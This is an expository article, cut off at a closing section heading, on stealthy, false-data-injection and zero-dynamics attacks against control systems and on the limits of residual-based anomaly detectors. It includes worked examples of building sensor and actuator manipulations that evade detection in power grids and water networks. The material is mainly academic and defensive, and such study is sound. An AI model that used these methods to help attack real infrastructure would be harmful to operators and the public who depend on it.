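# Stealthy and zero-dynamics attacks on control systems, and what anomaly detectors cannot see

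## How a residual-based detector decides that something is wrong

Control systems keep physical processes such as power grids, chemical reactors and water networks close to the conditions their operators want. Sensors measure the process, a computer calculates a correction, and pumps, valves or motors carry it out. Much of the data passing between them travels over networks that an intruder may be able to reach. Many systems therefore include an anomaly detector, a program that compares the sensor readings with the predictions of a mathematical model and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. A stealthy attack harms the process without setting off that alarm. Over the past two decades, control theorists have worked out when such attacks exist, how much damage they can do and how they can be detected. The answers depend on how the detector works, which can be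 illustrated with a single tank of water.

### The plant and its model

A water tank can serve as a simple example of a plant, the physical process under control. A pump fills the tank, an outlet drains it and a gauge reports the level once a minute. A plant's state is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it evolves. For the tank, the state is just the water level. The pump rate is the input and the gauge reading is the output. The controller uses feedback, running the pump harder when the gauge reads low and easing off when it reads high. Larger plants usually have more state quantities than sensors, so the operator gets less information from the output than the full state would provide.

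Engineers tend to measure everything as a deviation from the intended operating point. A level of 0 then means "where it should be", and a negative pump command means "less than usual". For small deviations a linear model often describes the plant well enough:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

The index k counts samples, x is the state, u the input and y the output. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B how the inputs affect it, and C which combination of state variables the sensors measure. The terms w and v are noise in the plant and in the sensors, usually assumed to be Gaussian with zero mean and independent from one sample to the next. For the tank, let x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + u(k) + w(k) and y(k) = x(k) + v(k), in centimetres. A fuller tank drains faster, so a fifth of any excess disappears each minute.

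### From prediction to alarm

In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) model the plant, the controller and the detector as separate components and place the detector next to the controller. There, with no gauge of its own in the tank, the detector receives only the readings that arrive over the network and the commands the controller has computed.

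From these two streams an observer maintains an estimate of the state, written x̂. An observer is a copy of the model that runs in software and that the incoming readings keep correcting:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L [y(k) − C x̂(k)]

The quantity in brackets is the residual, r(k), which is the reported output minus the output the model predicted. The gain L sets how far an unexpected reading shifts the estimate. A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimizes the average squared estimation error, given the variances of the noise. Murguia and Ruths (2017) point out in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that no other estimator does better when the noise is Gaussian.

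Noise keeps residuals from being exactly zero, so the detector needs a measure of their normal size. Suppose the tank's plant noise has variance 0.68 and its gauge noise has variance 1 (values chosen to give round numbers). The Kalman filter then settles at a gain of 0.4, and its estimate has an error variance of 1. The residual contains the estimation error and the gauge noise, so its normal variance is 1 + 1 = 2. In a plant with several sensors, the corresponding quantity is a covariance matrix, Σ = C P Cᵀ + R, where P is the covariance of the estimation error and R is that of the sensor noise.

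The chi-squared detector scales the squared residual by this normal variance,

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k),

and sounds an alarm when z(k) passes a threshold. With one gauge the formula is just r²/Σ. If the filter predicts a reading of 10 cm and the gauge reports 13, the residual is 3 and z is 9/2, or 4.5. If the gauge reports 14, z is 16/2, or 8.

The alarm threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. In normal operation, z follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are outputs. Murguia and Ruths set the threshold so that, without a fault or attack, z exceeds it in exactly the desired fraction of samples. For one output and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 6.63, which corresponds to a residual 2.58 standard deviations from zero. The reading of 13 cm (z = 4.5) therefore passes, and the reading of 14 cm (z = 8) triggers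 the alarm.

| False-alarm rate, one output | Threshold on z | Residual, in standard deviations | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3.84 | 1.96 | 20 samples |
| 1 per cent | 6.63 | 2.58 | 100 samples |
| 0.1 per cent | 10.83 | 3.29 | 1,000 samples |
| 1 in 86,400 | 19.2 | 4.4 | 86,400 samples |

If one sample in a hundred triggers a false alarm, a detector that samples once a second will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The last row of the table gives the threshold for one false alarm a day at the same sampling rate.

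A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of small failures. In 1975 Bueno, Chow and colleagues studied this trade-off on a simplified model of the F-8 aircraft, in research for NASA published as *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*. For a test statistic with two degrees of freedom, they computed a false-alarm probability of 8.2 per cent at a threshold of 5, 3.0 per cent at 7, 0.67 per cent at 10 and 0.09 per cent at 14. False alarms were more frequent in simulations without any failure. At the threshold of 5, distinct false alarms amounted to between 10 and 15 per cent of samples, which they attributed to averaging only two runs. The detector caught large failures almost at once at every threshold, but when the threshold was high it caught small ones late, and sometimes not before the run ended.

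### Adding up small deviations

The chi-squared test evaluates each sample separately, so it does not account for how long a residual persists. A residual of two standard deviations is unremarkable in one sample but a strong sign of trouble in fifty consecutive samples. One remedy is to average over time. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a chi-squared detector that compares the mean of z over a fixed window of recent samples with a threshold.

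The CUSUM detector, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total. In the version that Murguia and Ruths analyse, the total S starts at zero and changes at each sample according to

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b).

When S exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The bias b is a constant deduction that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. In normal operation z averages m, the number of outputs, so b has to be larger than m. Otherwise the total drifts upward until it reaches the threshold, however high the threshold is. A much larger bias cancels out real faults along with the noise. For one gauge and a bias of 1.5, if z is 4 at every sample, the total grows by 2.5 each time and passes a threshold of 12 on the fifth sample. The chi-squared detector with its threshold at 6.63 would not raise an alarm on any of these samples.

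Tuning a CUSUM takes more work. Its false-alarm rate is 1 divided by the average run length, the mean number of samples before a false alarm, and there is generally no exact formula for that length. Murguia and Ruths approximate it by dividing the range of S into small intervals and treating S as a Markov chain that moves between them and ends at an alarm. They then adjust τ to get the desired rate. They give both detectors the same false-alarm rate before comparing them, which keeps the comparison fair, since any detector looks sensitive if it is allowed frequent false alarms.

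### Faults and opponents

Residual-based detectors combine statistical tests with methods for finding broken sensors and actuators, and neither was designed with intruders in mind. The statistics go back to Abraham Wald's work on sequential testing, published as a book in 1947, and to E. S. Page, who devised the CUSUM procedure to detect a change in the mean of a random quantity. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covers statistical tests on a filter's "innovations", as engineers call the residuals of a Kalman filter. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes the residual-based structure in much the form it has today. A filter designed on the assumption that no abrupt change will occur predicts the output, and a large difference between the prediction and the actual output is taken as a sign of failure.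 The applications Willsky lists include electrocardiograms, freeway monitoring and the tracking of manoeuvring vehicles.

Bueno and colleagues built their detector around four kinds of failure: a sudden jump or a lasting step, in either the state or a sensor. Each produces a characteristic pattern in the residuals, which the engineer can compute in advance and look for.

An attacker need not produce any of the four. Sandberg and Teixeira (2016), in *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability*, note that classical fault diagnosis deals with disturbances and faults that arise independently, whereas attackers may coordinate changes to several signals and make them resemble natural disturbances. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, make the same distinction. A fault typically disturbs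 the Gaussian pattern of the residual, which triggers a response from the chi-squared test, but an attacker who knows the system can choose false data that preserves the pattern.

To set a false-alarm rate, an engineer needs only the distribution of the residual in normal operation, which the model supplies and past data can check. To compute the chance of detecting a problem, the engineer also needs the distribution of the residual when something is wrong. There is some basis for guessing that distribution for a sticking valve, but none for an attack, because, as Murguia and Ruths observe, the adversary may induce an arbitrary sequence whose statistics change over time. The threshold of 6.63 therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate in normal operation but not a detection rate under attack, and any threshold allows an attacker to do some harm without triggering an alarm.

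In their review of the field, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the common worst-case assumption that the adversary knows the plant model, the controller, the detector and its threshold. They acknowledge that real adversaries may know only part of this, or none of it, but keep the assumption as a benchmark. However, according to *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), most passive detectors, which inject no test signal of their own, still derive from fault diagnosis and generally treat false data as an ordinary anomaly.

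### What the detector never measures

Every variant of the detector is limited because it works from the output and a model, never from the state, where the harm occurs. In a review, Anand and colleagues simulate seven connected water tanks in which the operator measures the level in tank 1 but judges performance by the level in tank 6. Under false pump commands, the signal that the detector checks at tank 1 stays below its threshold while the level in tank 6 moves well away from its reference.

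A smaller invented system shows the same gap with arithmetic that fits on a page, and the later sections use it repeatedly. It has two state quantities, one input and one output:

x1(k+1) = 0.5 x1(k) + u(k)

x2(k+1) = 0.8 x2(k) + u(k)

y(k) = 2 x1(k) − x2(k)

In matrix form, A is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.8, B is a column of two ones, and C is the row (2, −1). The states are like the levels of two stores fed by the same pump, although a gauge would not normally measure 2x1 − x2. The system is stable. With no input, x1 halves and x2 falls by a fifth at every sample, so the state goes from (10, 10) to (5, 8), then (2.5, 6.4), and on towards zero. A constant input of 1 takes the state to (2, 5) and holds it there.

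We assume that the sensor adds noise of variance 1 to y and that nothing else disturbs the plant. The gain of a Kalman filter for this system settles to zero because the plant is stable and has no process noise, so the model alone predicts the state perfectly once any initial error has died away. The detector is then a simulation that receives the same commands as the plant. Its residual is pure sensor noise, and the 1 per cent alarm sounds when the residual rises above 2.58 or falls below −2.58.

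If a faulty valve adds 4 units to every command, the residual averages 4 at the next sample, z is around 16, and the alarm very probably sounds. A fault of 1 unit is harder to catch. The average residual starts at 1, rises to 1.2, then falls and settles at −1. The sign flips because x2, which enters the output negatively, responds more slowly than x1 but ends up 5 away from its predicted value, while x1 ends up only 2 away. The chi-squared alarm then goes off in about 6 per cent of samples instead of 1 per cent, which an inattentive operator could miss for a while. A CUSUM with a bias of 1.5 will eventually detect the fault whatever its threshold, because the average of z has risen from 1 to 2 and the total now climbs by about 0.5 per sample.

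A single reading is not enough to determine the state. The output is 0 when the state is (0, 0), but also when it is (1, 2) or (100, 200). Two successive readings are normally enough. Without noise, y(k) equals 2 x1(k) − x2(k), and y(k+1) equals x1(k) − 0.8 x2(k) + u(k), so anyone who knows u(k) can solve for x1(k) and x2(k). But u(k) is the command that reached the plant, and the detector has only the command that the controller sent. If someone alters the command on the way, u(k) becomes a third unknown in the two equations, and some motions of x1 and x2 leave the output unchanged.

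## Undetectable attacks and why they exist

To say when an altered input can leave the readings unchanged, one needs a definition of "undetectable" that does not depend on a particular alarm or threshold. The usual one comes from Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012). They treat the attack as an unknown signal u that enters the plant, the sensors or both:

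x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

Here B and D specify which components the intruder controls. A state attack, such as a falsified pump command, acts through B and changes the physical motion. An output attack acts through D and changes only the readings. The model omits the controller's commands because, in a linear system, the monitor can calculate their effect and subtract it.

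Write y(x0, u, t) for the output at time t of a plant that starts in state x0 under attack u. The attack is undetectable if, for some starting states x1 and x2,

y(x1, u, t) = y(x2, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is the sensor readings when the plant starts at x1 and is under attack. The right side is the readings it would produce if it had started at x2 with no attack. When the two are equal at every moment, the readings can be fully explained without an attack.

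### The unknown starting state

If the water tank has no noise and its pump runs at the usual rate, any excess in the level shrinks by a fifth each minute. The level starts 10 cm too high, and an intruder controls the gauge. The intruder can subtract 5 cm from the first reading and shrink the subtraction by a fifth each minute, or subtract 5 cm from every reading.

| Minute | True level (cm) | Reading, shrinking subtraction | Reading, constant subtraction |
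|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 2.56 | 0.12 |

The shrinking subtraction produces exactly the readings of an untouched tank that started at 5 cm, so that attack is undetectable. The constant subtraction begins with the same false reading, but the readings then fall faster than any untouched tank's could, which makes the attack detectable.

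The first attack works only because the operator does not know the tank's starting state. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015), in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information*, worked out how much it helps to give the detector some facts about the starting state that the attacker cannot alter. For instance, a remotely controlled vehicle starts at rest, so its initial velocity is known even if its position is not. An attack is then undetectable only if its effect on the output matches that of a shift in the starting state that the known facts do not rule out.

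If the detector knows the full starting state, the only undetectable attacks left are those that add nothing to the output. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) calls these attacks "perfectly undetectable" and rates each component by how many components an attacker must compromise to carry out such an attack using that component. These attacks are possible even on the tank, where an intruder who controls both the pump and the gauge can raise the level and subtract the rise from every reading. Knowing that the tank started at 10 cm does not help the detector find the attack.

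Chen and colleagues show that even if the readings during an attack have had an innocent explanation so far, the attack may become detectable later, whatever the attacker does next. The attacker can remain undetectable indefinitely only if some future input can keep the difference between the true state and the state in the innocent explanation out of the readings.

None of this refers to an alarm rule. A deterministic monitor that receives identical data from an attacked plant and an unattacked one must give the same result for both, so it can detect the attack only if it also raises a false alarm on the unattacked plant. Chen and colleagues exclude that case by considering only detectors that never raise a false alarm. Whether the two plants can have starting states that produce identical data depends on the plant, the sensors and the compromised components.

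Attacks that do not meet the definition of undetectable can be caught, at least in the noise-free model. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) constructs an observer for the case where the compromised components allow no undetectable attack and the starting state is known. Its residual stays at zero if and only if there is no attack. If the starting state is unknown, the observer has to start from a guess, and a wrong guess produces a residual that decays exponentially even without an attack. This residual can mask an attack that fades at least as fast.

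### Static monitors

A static monitor uses the sensor matrix C to check the readings y from one moment at a time. It can test only whether some state x would have produced them, which means y = Cx. The values of Cx over all possible states form the range of C, and the monitor's residual is the part of y outside this range.

A static monitor checks whether the measurements equal C times some state. A state attack changes the plant's state, but uncorrupted sensors still report C times the new state, so the measurements always pass. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore conclude that no static monitor can detect a state attack. An output attack is undetectable to such a monitor exactly when the false data lie in the range of C.

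With one gauge on the tank, every number is a possible level, so a static monitor accepts both columns of false readings in the table. With two gauges on the same tank, the range of C consists of pairs of equal numbers, so the monitor catches an intruder who falsifies one gauge but misses one who shifts both by the same amount. In general, to corrupt k sensors undetected, an attacker needs a state x for which Cx has exactly k nonzero entries.

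The best-known case comes from electricity grids. A control centre estimates the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its nodes (engineers call the nodes buses), from meter readings z = Hx + e, where H plays the part of C and e is meter error. It finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and applies a chi-squared test to the residual z − Hx̂. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, consider an attacker who adds a = Hc to the readings, for some vector c. The estimate moves by exactly c, and the new residual is

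(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass whenever the original readings would have, whatever the threshold and however large c is. Meter noise does not help the defender, because it contributes the same amount to the residual with or without the attack. Power engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that are consistent with one another, but those methods also assume that bad readings usually enlarge the residual. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually insert a chosen error into one state variable by compromising ten meters.

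Such an attack is difficult to carry out in practice. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version of *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, point out that the grid's configuration changes with maintenance and outages, and normally only the control centres know the current one. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice a problem that the software does not detect.

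### Dynamic monitors

A dynamic monitor also uses the plant's laws of motion to compare readings across time. It detects the constant subtraction in the table at the second reading, which is 3 cm instead of 4. It also detects every attack on the tank's pump alone, because an untampered gauge shows any change in the level. To evade a dynamic monitor, false data must be consistent with the plant's motion at every instant.

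Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the compromised components allow an undetectable attack exactly when the system from attack to output has an invariant zero. That is a number s for which some x other than zero and some g satisfy

(sI − A) x = B g and C x + D g = 0.

The proof begins with linearity. Outputs of a linear system can be subtracted from one another, so

y(x1, u, t) − y(x2, 0, t) = y(x1 − x2, u, t).

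The two histories agree if and only if the right side is zero at all times. An undetectable attack is therefore an input that, from some starting state, holds the output at exactly zero. The zero dynamics are the motions the state can still make while the output stays at zero.

If there is an invariant zero s, one such input is g, sg, s²g, and so on, applied from state x. By the first equation, Ax + Bg = sx, so the state is multiplied by s at every step. The output after k steps is sᵏ(Cx + Dg), which is zero by the second equation.

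The converse follows from linear algebra. The starting states from which some input can hold the output at zero form a subspace, and a suitable feedback rule keeps the state inside it. Under that rule, the plant's motion is a linear map from the subspace to itself. If the subspace contains more than the zero state, this map has an eigenvector, which serves as x, and its eigenvalue serves as s. Both may be complex, in which case the hidden motion oscillates.

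For the tank with a compromised gauge, s is 0.8, x is 1 and g is −1, which gives the shrinking subtraction in the table. The system with two stores and the output 2x1 − x2 has an invariant zero from the pump command to the output at s = 1.1, with x = (1, 2) and g = 0.6. The first equation holds because 0.6 × 1 and 0.3 × 2 both equal 0.6, and the second because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. An altered pump command can therefore escape every dynamic monitor on the two stores, though not on the tank. An attack can meet the definition whether or not it does harm. The discrepancy in the tank dies out because s is less than 1, but the hidden motion in the two stores can grow because s is greater than 1.

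The same equations give the number of components an attacker needs. For any s and any nonzero x, the attacker must control every state equation that x violates and every sensor on which x would show, so the total is the number of nonzero entries in (sI − A)x plus the number in Cx. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) still cites this work as the first to treat attacks on sensors and actuators together.

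A monitor that uses the system's dynamics can detect attacks that a static monitor misses. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare the two on a standard test grid with 14 buses. The sensors measure the power entering at every bus, the flow on every line and the rotor angle of one generator, and the attacker can falsify everything except the angle. An attacker can fool the static monitor by falsifying as few as four measurements. The dynamic monitor can detect any attack, even one that falsifies every measurement except the angle, because it can reconstruct the whole state from the angle over time and check the other sensors against that state.

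That result requires a trustworthy angle, an attacker who leaves the physical grid alone, an accurate dynamic model, and a steady stream of measurements. In their 2011 paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues explain that grids had relied on static methods partly because communication links were too slow and dynamic models too hard to obtain. They argue that newer sensors and faster links had removed both obstacles.

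Consider a model water network with three tanks, two reservoirs, two pumps, 96 junctions and seven pressure sensors. An intruder draws water from a reservoir, falsifies the one sensor that would show the loss, and adjusts a pump so that pressures elsewhere do not change. Even a dynamic monitor cannot detect this attack. More pressure sensors elsewhere would not help, because the pressures there stay the same, but a flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would force the intruder to falsify that reading too.

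### Active monitors

An active monitor does everything a dynamic monitor does and also injects a test signal w that the attacker does not know. It seems that this ought to help, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the test signal has no influence on whether undetectable attacks exist. By superposition, the output splits into two parts,

y(x1 + x2, u, w, t) = y(x1, u, 0, t) + y(x2, 0, w, t),

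one due to the attack and one due to the test signal. The second part is the same in the attacked history and the innocent one, so it cancels when the two are compared. An input that adds nothing to the output adds nothing whatever else is going on in the plant, and the intruder can design it without knowing w.

Test signals expose weaker attacks, such as replay. An intruder who replays old readings also replays the response to an old test signal, which a monitor can notice. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack. Their theorem covers signals added to a plant whose matrices A, B and C stay fixed, so it does not rule out defences that change the plant or its sensors.

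### Finding weak points from a diagram

Computing invariant zeros requires numerical values for the whole model, but a good deal can be learned from a diagram of what influences what. The diagram has a point for each attacked input, state variable and sensor, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. If the monitor knows the starting state, the test is whether every attacked input can have its own path to a sensor, with no point shared between paths.

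If there are fewer separate paths from the attacked inputs to the sensors than there are inputs, an undetectable attack exists for every choice of numerical values, because the inputs' effects must pass through a bottleneck where the attacker can make them cancel. If every input can have its own separate path, almost no choice of values allows an undetectable attack. To prove this, Pasqualetti and colleagues delete every arrow outside such a set of paths, which leaves each input with its own sensor and makes every attack detectable. One example like this is enough to prove the general claim, because the values that allow undetectable attacks are solutions of a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere vanishes only on a set of measure zero.

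The tank with a compromised pump and a compromised gauge fails the test because two attacked inputs cannot have separate paths to a single reading. A test grid with three generators also fails, though less obviously. The intruder disturbs two loads, and the monitor measures the first generator's angle and frequency, but every path from the loads to those sensors runs through that generator's frequency. In simulation, the attack destabilized the other two generators while the first showed no deviation.

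Replacing the frequency measurement with a voltage angle elsewhere in the grid opens a second path and removes this weakness. If the starting state is unknown, other weaknesses remain because the system still has four invariant zeros. All four have negative real parts, so in continuous time the hidden motion fades. The two stores show the same difference between known and unknown starting states. A path connects the pump to the output, and a monitor given the starting state will detect any change to the command in the next reading, but the system still has an invariant zero at 1.1. When the starting state is unknown, the diagram is only a first check, and the analyst also has to compute the zeros.

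### Testing the assumptions

The theorems assume an exactly known, noiseless linear plant and an attacker who knows the model, sees the full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Relaxing these assumptions can help either the attacker or the defender.

Noise helps attackers avoid detection. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that the signal w in the superposition argument could also be noise, so an attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it. Noise can also hide attacks that would otherwise be visible, if their effects look like ordinary fluctuations.

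Because the assumed attacker is all-knowing, a proof that the compromised components allow no undetectable attack holds for every attacker, whereas a proof that they do allow one shows only that someone with enough knowledge could mount it. The knowledge required varies from case to case. In the water-network example, the attacker needs to know only how the reservoir's pressure affects the pump junction, not the starting state or a model of the whole network.

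An attacker with a slightly wrong model leaves traces. Suppose the intruder at the gauge believes the tank loses a tenth of its excess each minute, and subtracts 5, 4.5 and 4.05 cm. The readings are then 5, 3.5 and 2.35 cm instead of 5, 4 and 3.2. Without noise, the second reading reveals the attack. With a gauge whose errors have a variance of 1, a discrepancy of half a centimetre would rarely set off an alarm. Errors in the defender's model similarly help hide the attack, because the operator must tolerate nonzero residuals.

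Linearity is the most important assumption, because both the invariant-zero theorem and the superposition argument depend on it. A hidden motion that keeps growing will eventually leave the range of small deviations where the linear model holds, and the cancellation that hid it from the readings is then no longer guaranteed. The grid attack of Liu and colleagues has the same limitation. It uses a linear approximation of power flow that becomes inaccurate on large grids, and they expect the attack may be less effective there. For a real plant, an invariant zero is therefore good evidence of a weakness near the operating point, but it does not show that an attacker can do unlimited damage undetected.

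### Which signals the detector receives

A detector's position also determines what it can find. The control station records the commands it sent and the readings it received. A device at the plant records the commands that arrived and the readings before they were sent. An intruder on the network can make these records differ. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, define an attack as undetectable relative to one of these records if that record is the same as it would have been without the attack. They note that other researchers usually call an attack "stealthy" relative to a type of detector, typically an observer at the control station. A different detector may still catch an attack that such an observer misses.

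An attack is undetectable from the control station exactly when it subtracts from the readings whatever effect its false commands have on them. The pump-and-gauge attack on the tank does this. A zero-dynamics attack is also undetectable, because its false command has no effect on the output, leaving nothing to subtract.

At the plant, whether an altered command is detected can depend on the choice of detector. Suppose the tank's controller sets the pump command to −0.3 times the reading. The level is 10 cm, so the controller sends −3, and an intruder changes this to 1. The level a minute later is 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 cm. An observer at the tank, which receives the altered command, also predicts 9 cm, so its residual is zero. But a device that applies the controller's rule to the same reading calculates a command of −3, receives 1, and reports a difference of 4. Li and colleagues call this difference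 the input residual. Gauge noise does not affect it, because the controller and the device use the same noisy reading.

From this they derive that any network attack that changes the plant's behaviour is detectable from the signals at the plant. This is less surprising given that they define a change in behaviour as a change in the commands that arrive or the readings that leave, both of which the plant-side device records. The practical advance is the input residual, which turns the definition into a working detector. The device must know the controller's rule and any reference signal the operator has set, and it needs a well-protected channel for reporting alarms.

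An intruder can also do the reverse of a stealthy attack by choosing false commands and readings whose effects on the plant cancel, so that the tank operates normally while the detector at the control station sounds repeated false alarms. Li and colleagues warn that this could cut production, and could also degrade control if the alarms trigger an automatic response to a nonexistent fault.

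## Zero dynamics, the motion that leaves the output at zero

The harm an undetectable attack can do depends on the zero dynamics, the motion of the state while the output stays at zero. In the two-store system with output 2x1 − x2, this motion grows by 10 per cent per sample. In other plants it dies out, and the attack has little effect.

### The matrix test

If the attacker alters only the commands, D is zero, and the two equations that define an invariant zero fit into one matrix. Written with z in place of s, and with a semicolon between its upper and lower rows, it is

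P(z) = [ zI − A, −B ; C, 0 ].

For most values of z, this matrix maps only the zero vector to zero. At an invariant zero, the matrix loses rank and also maps some nonzero vector to zero. Teixeira and colleagues explain that the lower part of that vector, g, is the direction of the inputs, and the upper part, x, is the starting state from which the inputs g, zg, z²g and so on keep the output at zero.

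For the two stores, the rows of the matrix are (z − 0.5, 0, −1), (0, z − 0.8, −1) and (2, −1, 0). Its determinant is z − 1.1, so the system's only zero is 1.1. Any multiple of the earlier solution also works, and half of it, x = (0.5, 1) with g = 0.3, gives convenient numbers.

Without input, a plant at (0.5, 1) would move to (0.25, 0.8), and the output would fall from 0 to −0.3. An input of 0.3 raises both stores by 0.3, which adds 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 to the output and cancels the fall. The state is then (0.55, 1.1), so the next input has to be 0.33, which moves the state to (0.605, 1.21). If the input at step k is 0.3 × 1.1ᵏ, the output stays at zero while the state grows by 10 per cent each step, reaching about 97 times its original size after 48 steps.

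### Zeros, poles and unobservable states

A plant's poles are the eigenvalues of A, the rates at which its state grows or decays without any input. The poles of the two stores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the system settles without input. Its zero of 1.1 also depends on where the input enters and what the sensors measure. An unstable zero does not make the system itself unstable, as *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) also notes for cars.

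An unstable zero can still have a visible effect on the output in ordinary operation. In the example of the two stores, a valve fault of 1 unit made the output rise at first and then settle below zero. This initial move in the wrong direction is typical of plants with one real zero above 1 and makes them hard to control quickly, a problem that was familiar long before attacks became a concern.

Changing the sensor moves the zero but not the poles. If the gauge on the two stores reported x1 + x2, the zero would be 0.65, and the hidden motion would shrink by 35 per cent a step. The same is true of cars. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) considers a car whose sensor measures only the yaw rate, the speed at which the body rotates about a vertical axis. The hidden motion is then a sideways slide without rotation, and it dies out. If the sensor measures lateral acceleration instead,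 the car has a different zero, and *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* finds that this zero may be stable or unstable depending on the model's coefficients.

Feedback, by contrast, moves the poles but not the zeros. Suppose a controller subtracts 0.2 times the output from every command to the two stores. The poles shift from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.9, and the zero remains at 1.1. While the output is zero, the controller has nothing to respond to, so the hidden motion continues as before. Tsukamoto, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks* that changes of coordinates and state feedback both leave zeros unchanged. Retuning the controller therefore cannot remove an unstable zero.

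Zeros and poles coincide when an attacker falsifies the readings rather than the commands. The attacker can then subtract from the readings any motion that the plant can make on its own, and this hidden motion follows the poles. The shrinking subtraction on the water tank, whose rate of 0.8 equals the tank's pole, was an attack of this type. Shim, Back and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-dynamics Attack, Variations, and Countermeasures*, call it a pole-dynamics attack and show that it drives the state ever further away only when the plant is unstable without its controller.

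An unobservable state is a simpler blind spot. It is a combination of state quantities that never affects the output, even with no input hiding it. If the gauge reported x1 alone, the level of the second store would be unobservable, and its rate of 0.8 would appear as a zero with g = 0. The growing motion in the two stores, by contrast, disappears from the output only while the false input cancels its effect. Park, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Adversaries Against Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an unobservable state that is itself unstable. Almost any input would then make it grow without limit, so the attacker would need no model. They set the case aside because feedback cannot stabilize such a plant.

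A plant can therefore be controllable and observable, the two standard checks of a control design, and still have an unstable zero. It is controllable if inputs can steer it to any state, and observable if its outputs, together with known inputs, determine the state. The two stores meet both conditions, as does a pole balanced on a cart when the sensor measures position. When Tsukamoto and colleagues simulate a zero-dynamics attack on the cart and pole, the Kalman filter's estimates converge as if nothing were wrong, while the actual cart and pole diverge. According to Wolleswinkel, Mazo and Ferrari (2025), in *Zero Dynamics Attacks Subject to Actuator Saturation*, several definitions of a zero that textbooks distinguish agree for controllable and observable plants with finitely many zeros.

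### Starting from rest

The perfect cancellation in the two stores required the state to be at (0.5, 1) when the false input began, which an attacker cannot normally arrange. The state, measured as a deviation from where the plant would have been without the attack, is (0, 0) when the attack starts. Teixeira and colleagues warn that the attack may lose its stealth if (0, 0) is far from the starting state that the zero requires. The table shows the result of applying the same input, 0.3 × 1.1ᵏ, from rest.

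| Step k | False input | x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 2.49 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 3.36 | 6.72 | 0.01 |
| 48 | 29.1 | 48.5 | 97.0 | 0.00 |

The output at step k is 0.8ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ. The gap between the actual state and the state the attack requires starts at (−0.5, −1). The false input does not affect this gap, which decays at the rate set by the plant's poles. The output therefore peaks at 0.39 on step 2, then returns towards zero while the state keeps growing.

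A detector can catch this start-up trace. Sandberg and Teixeira cite an analysis in which a mismatch between the plant's initial condition and the attacker's may make the attack detectable. Detection isn't guaranteed, because an untouched plant that started at (−0.5, −1) would produce exactly the same trace, so the attack still meets the formal definition of undetectable. A detector designed with the information that the stores were at rest can rule out that starting point, at least when there is no noise.

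Noise makes the trace much harder to detect. The sensor on the two stores has a noise variance of 1, so the largest deviation is 0.39 standard deviations, and the trace is almost gone by step 20. The largest deviation raises the chance of a chi-squared alarm on step 2 from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Even a test designed for exactly this trace, with a known starting time and a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, would detect it only about 7 per cent of the time.

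The size of the start-up trace is proportional to the first false input. An attack that begins ten times larger reaches any given level of harm about 24 steps sooner, but its output peaks at 3.9, which gives the chi-squared detector about a 90% chance of raising an alarm on step 2 alone. An attack that begins ten times smaller takes about 24 steps longer, and its output peaks at 0.04. An unstable zero therefore lets an attacker make the attack harder to detect by starting smaller and waiting longer, so a detector that relies on the start-up trace mainly limits how fast the attack can proceed.

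### Growth, decay and the edge of safety

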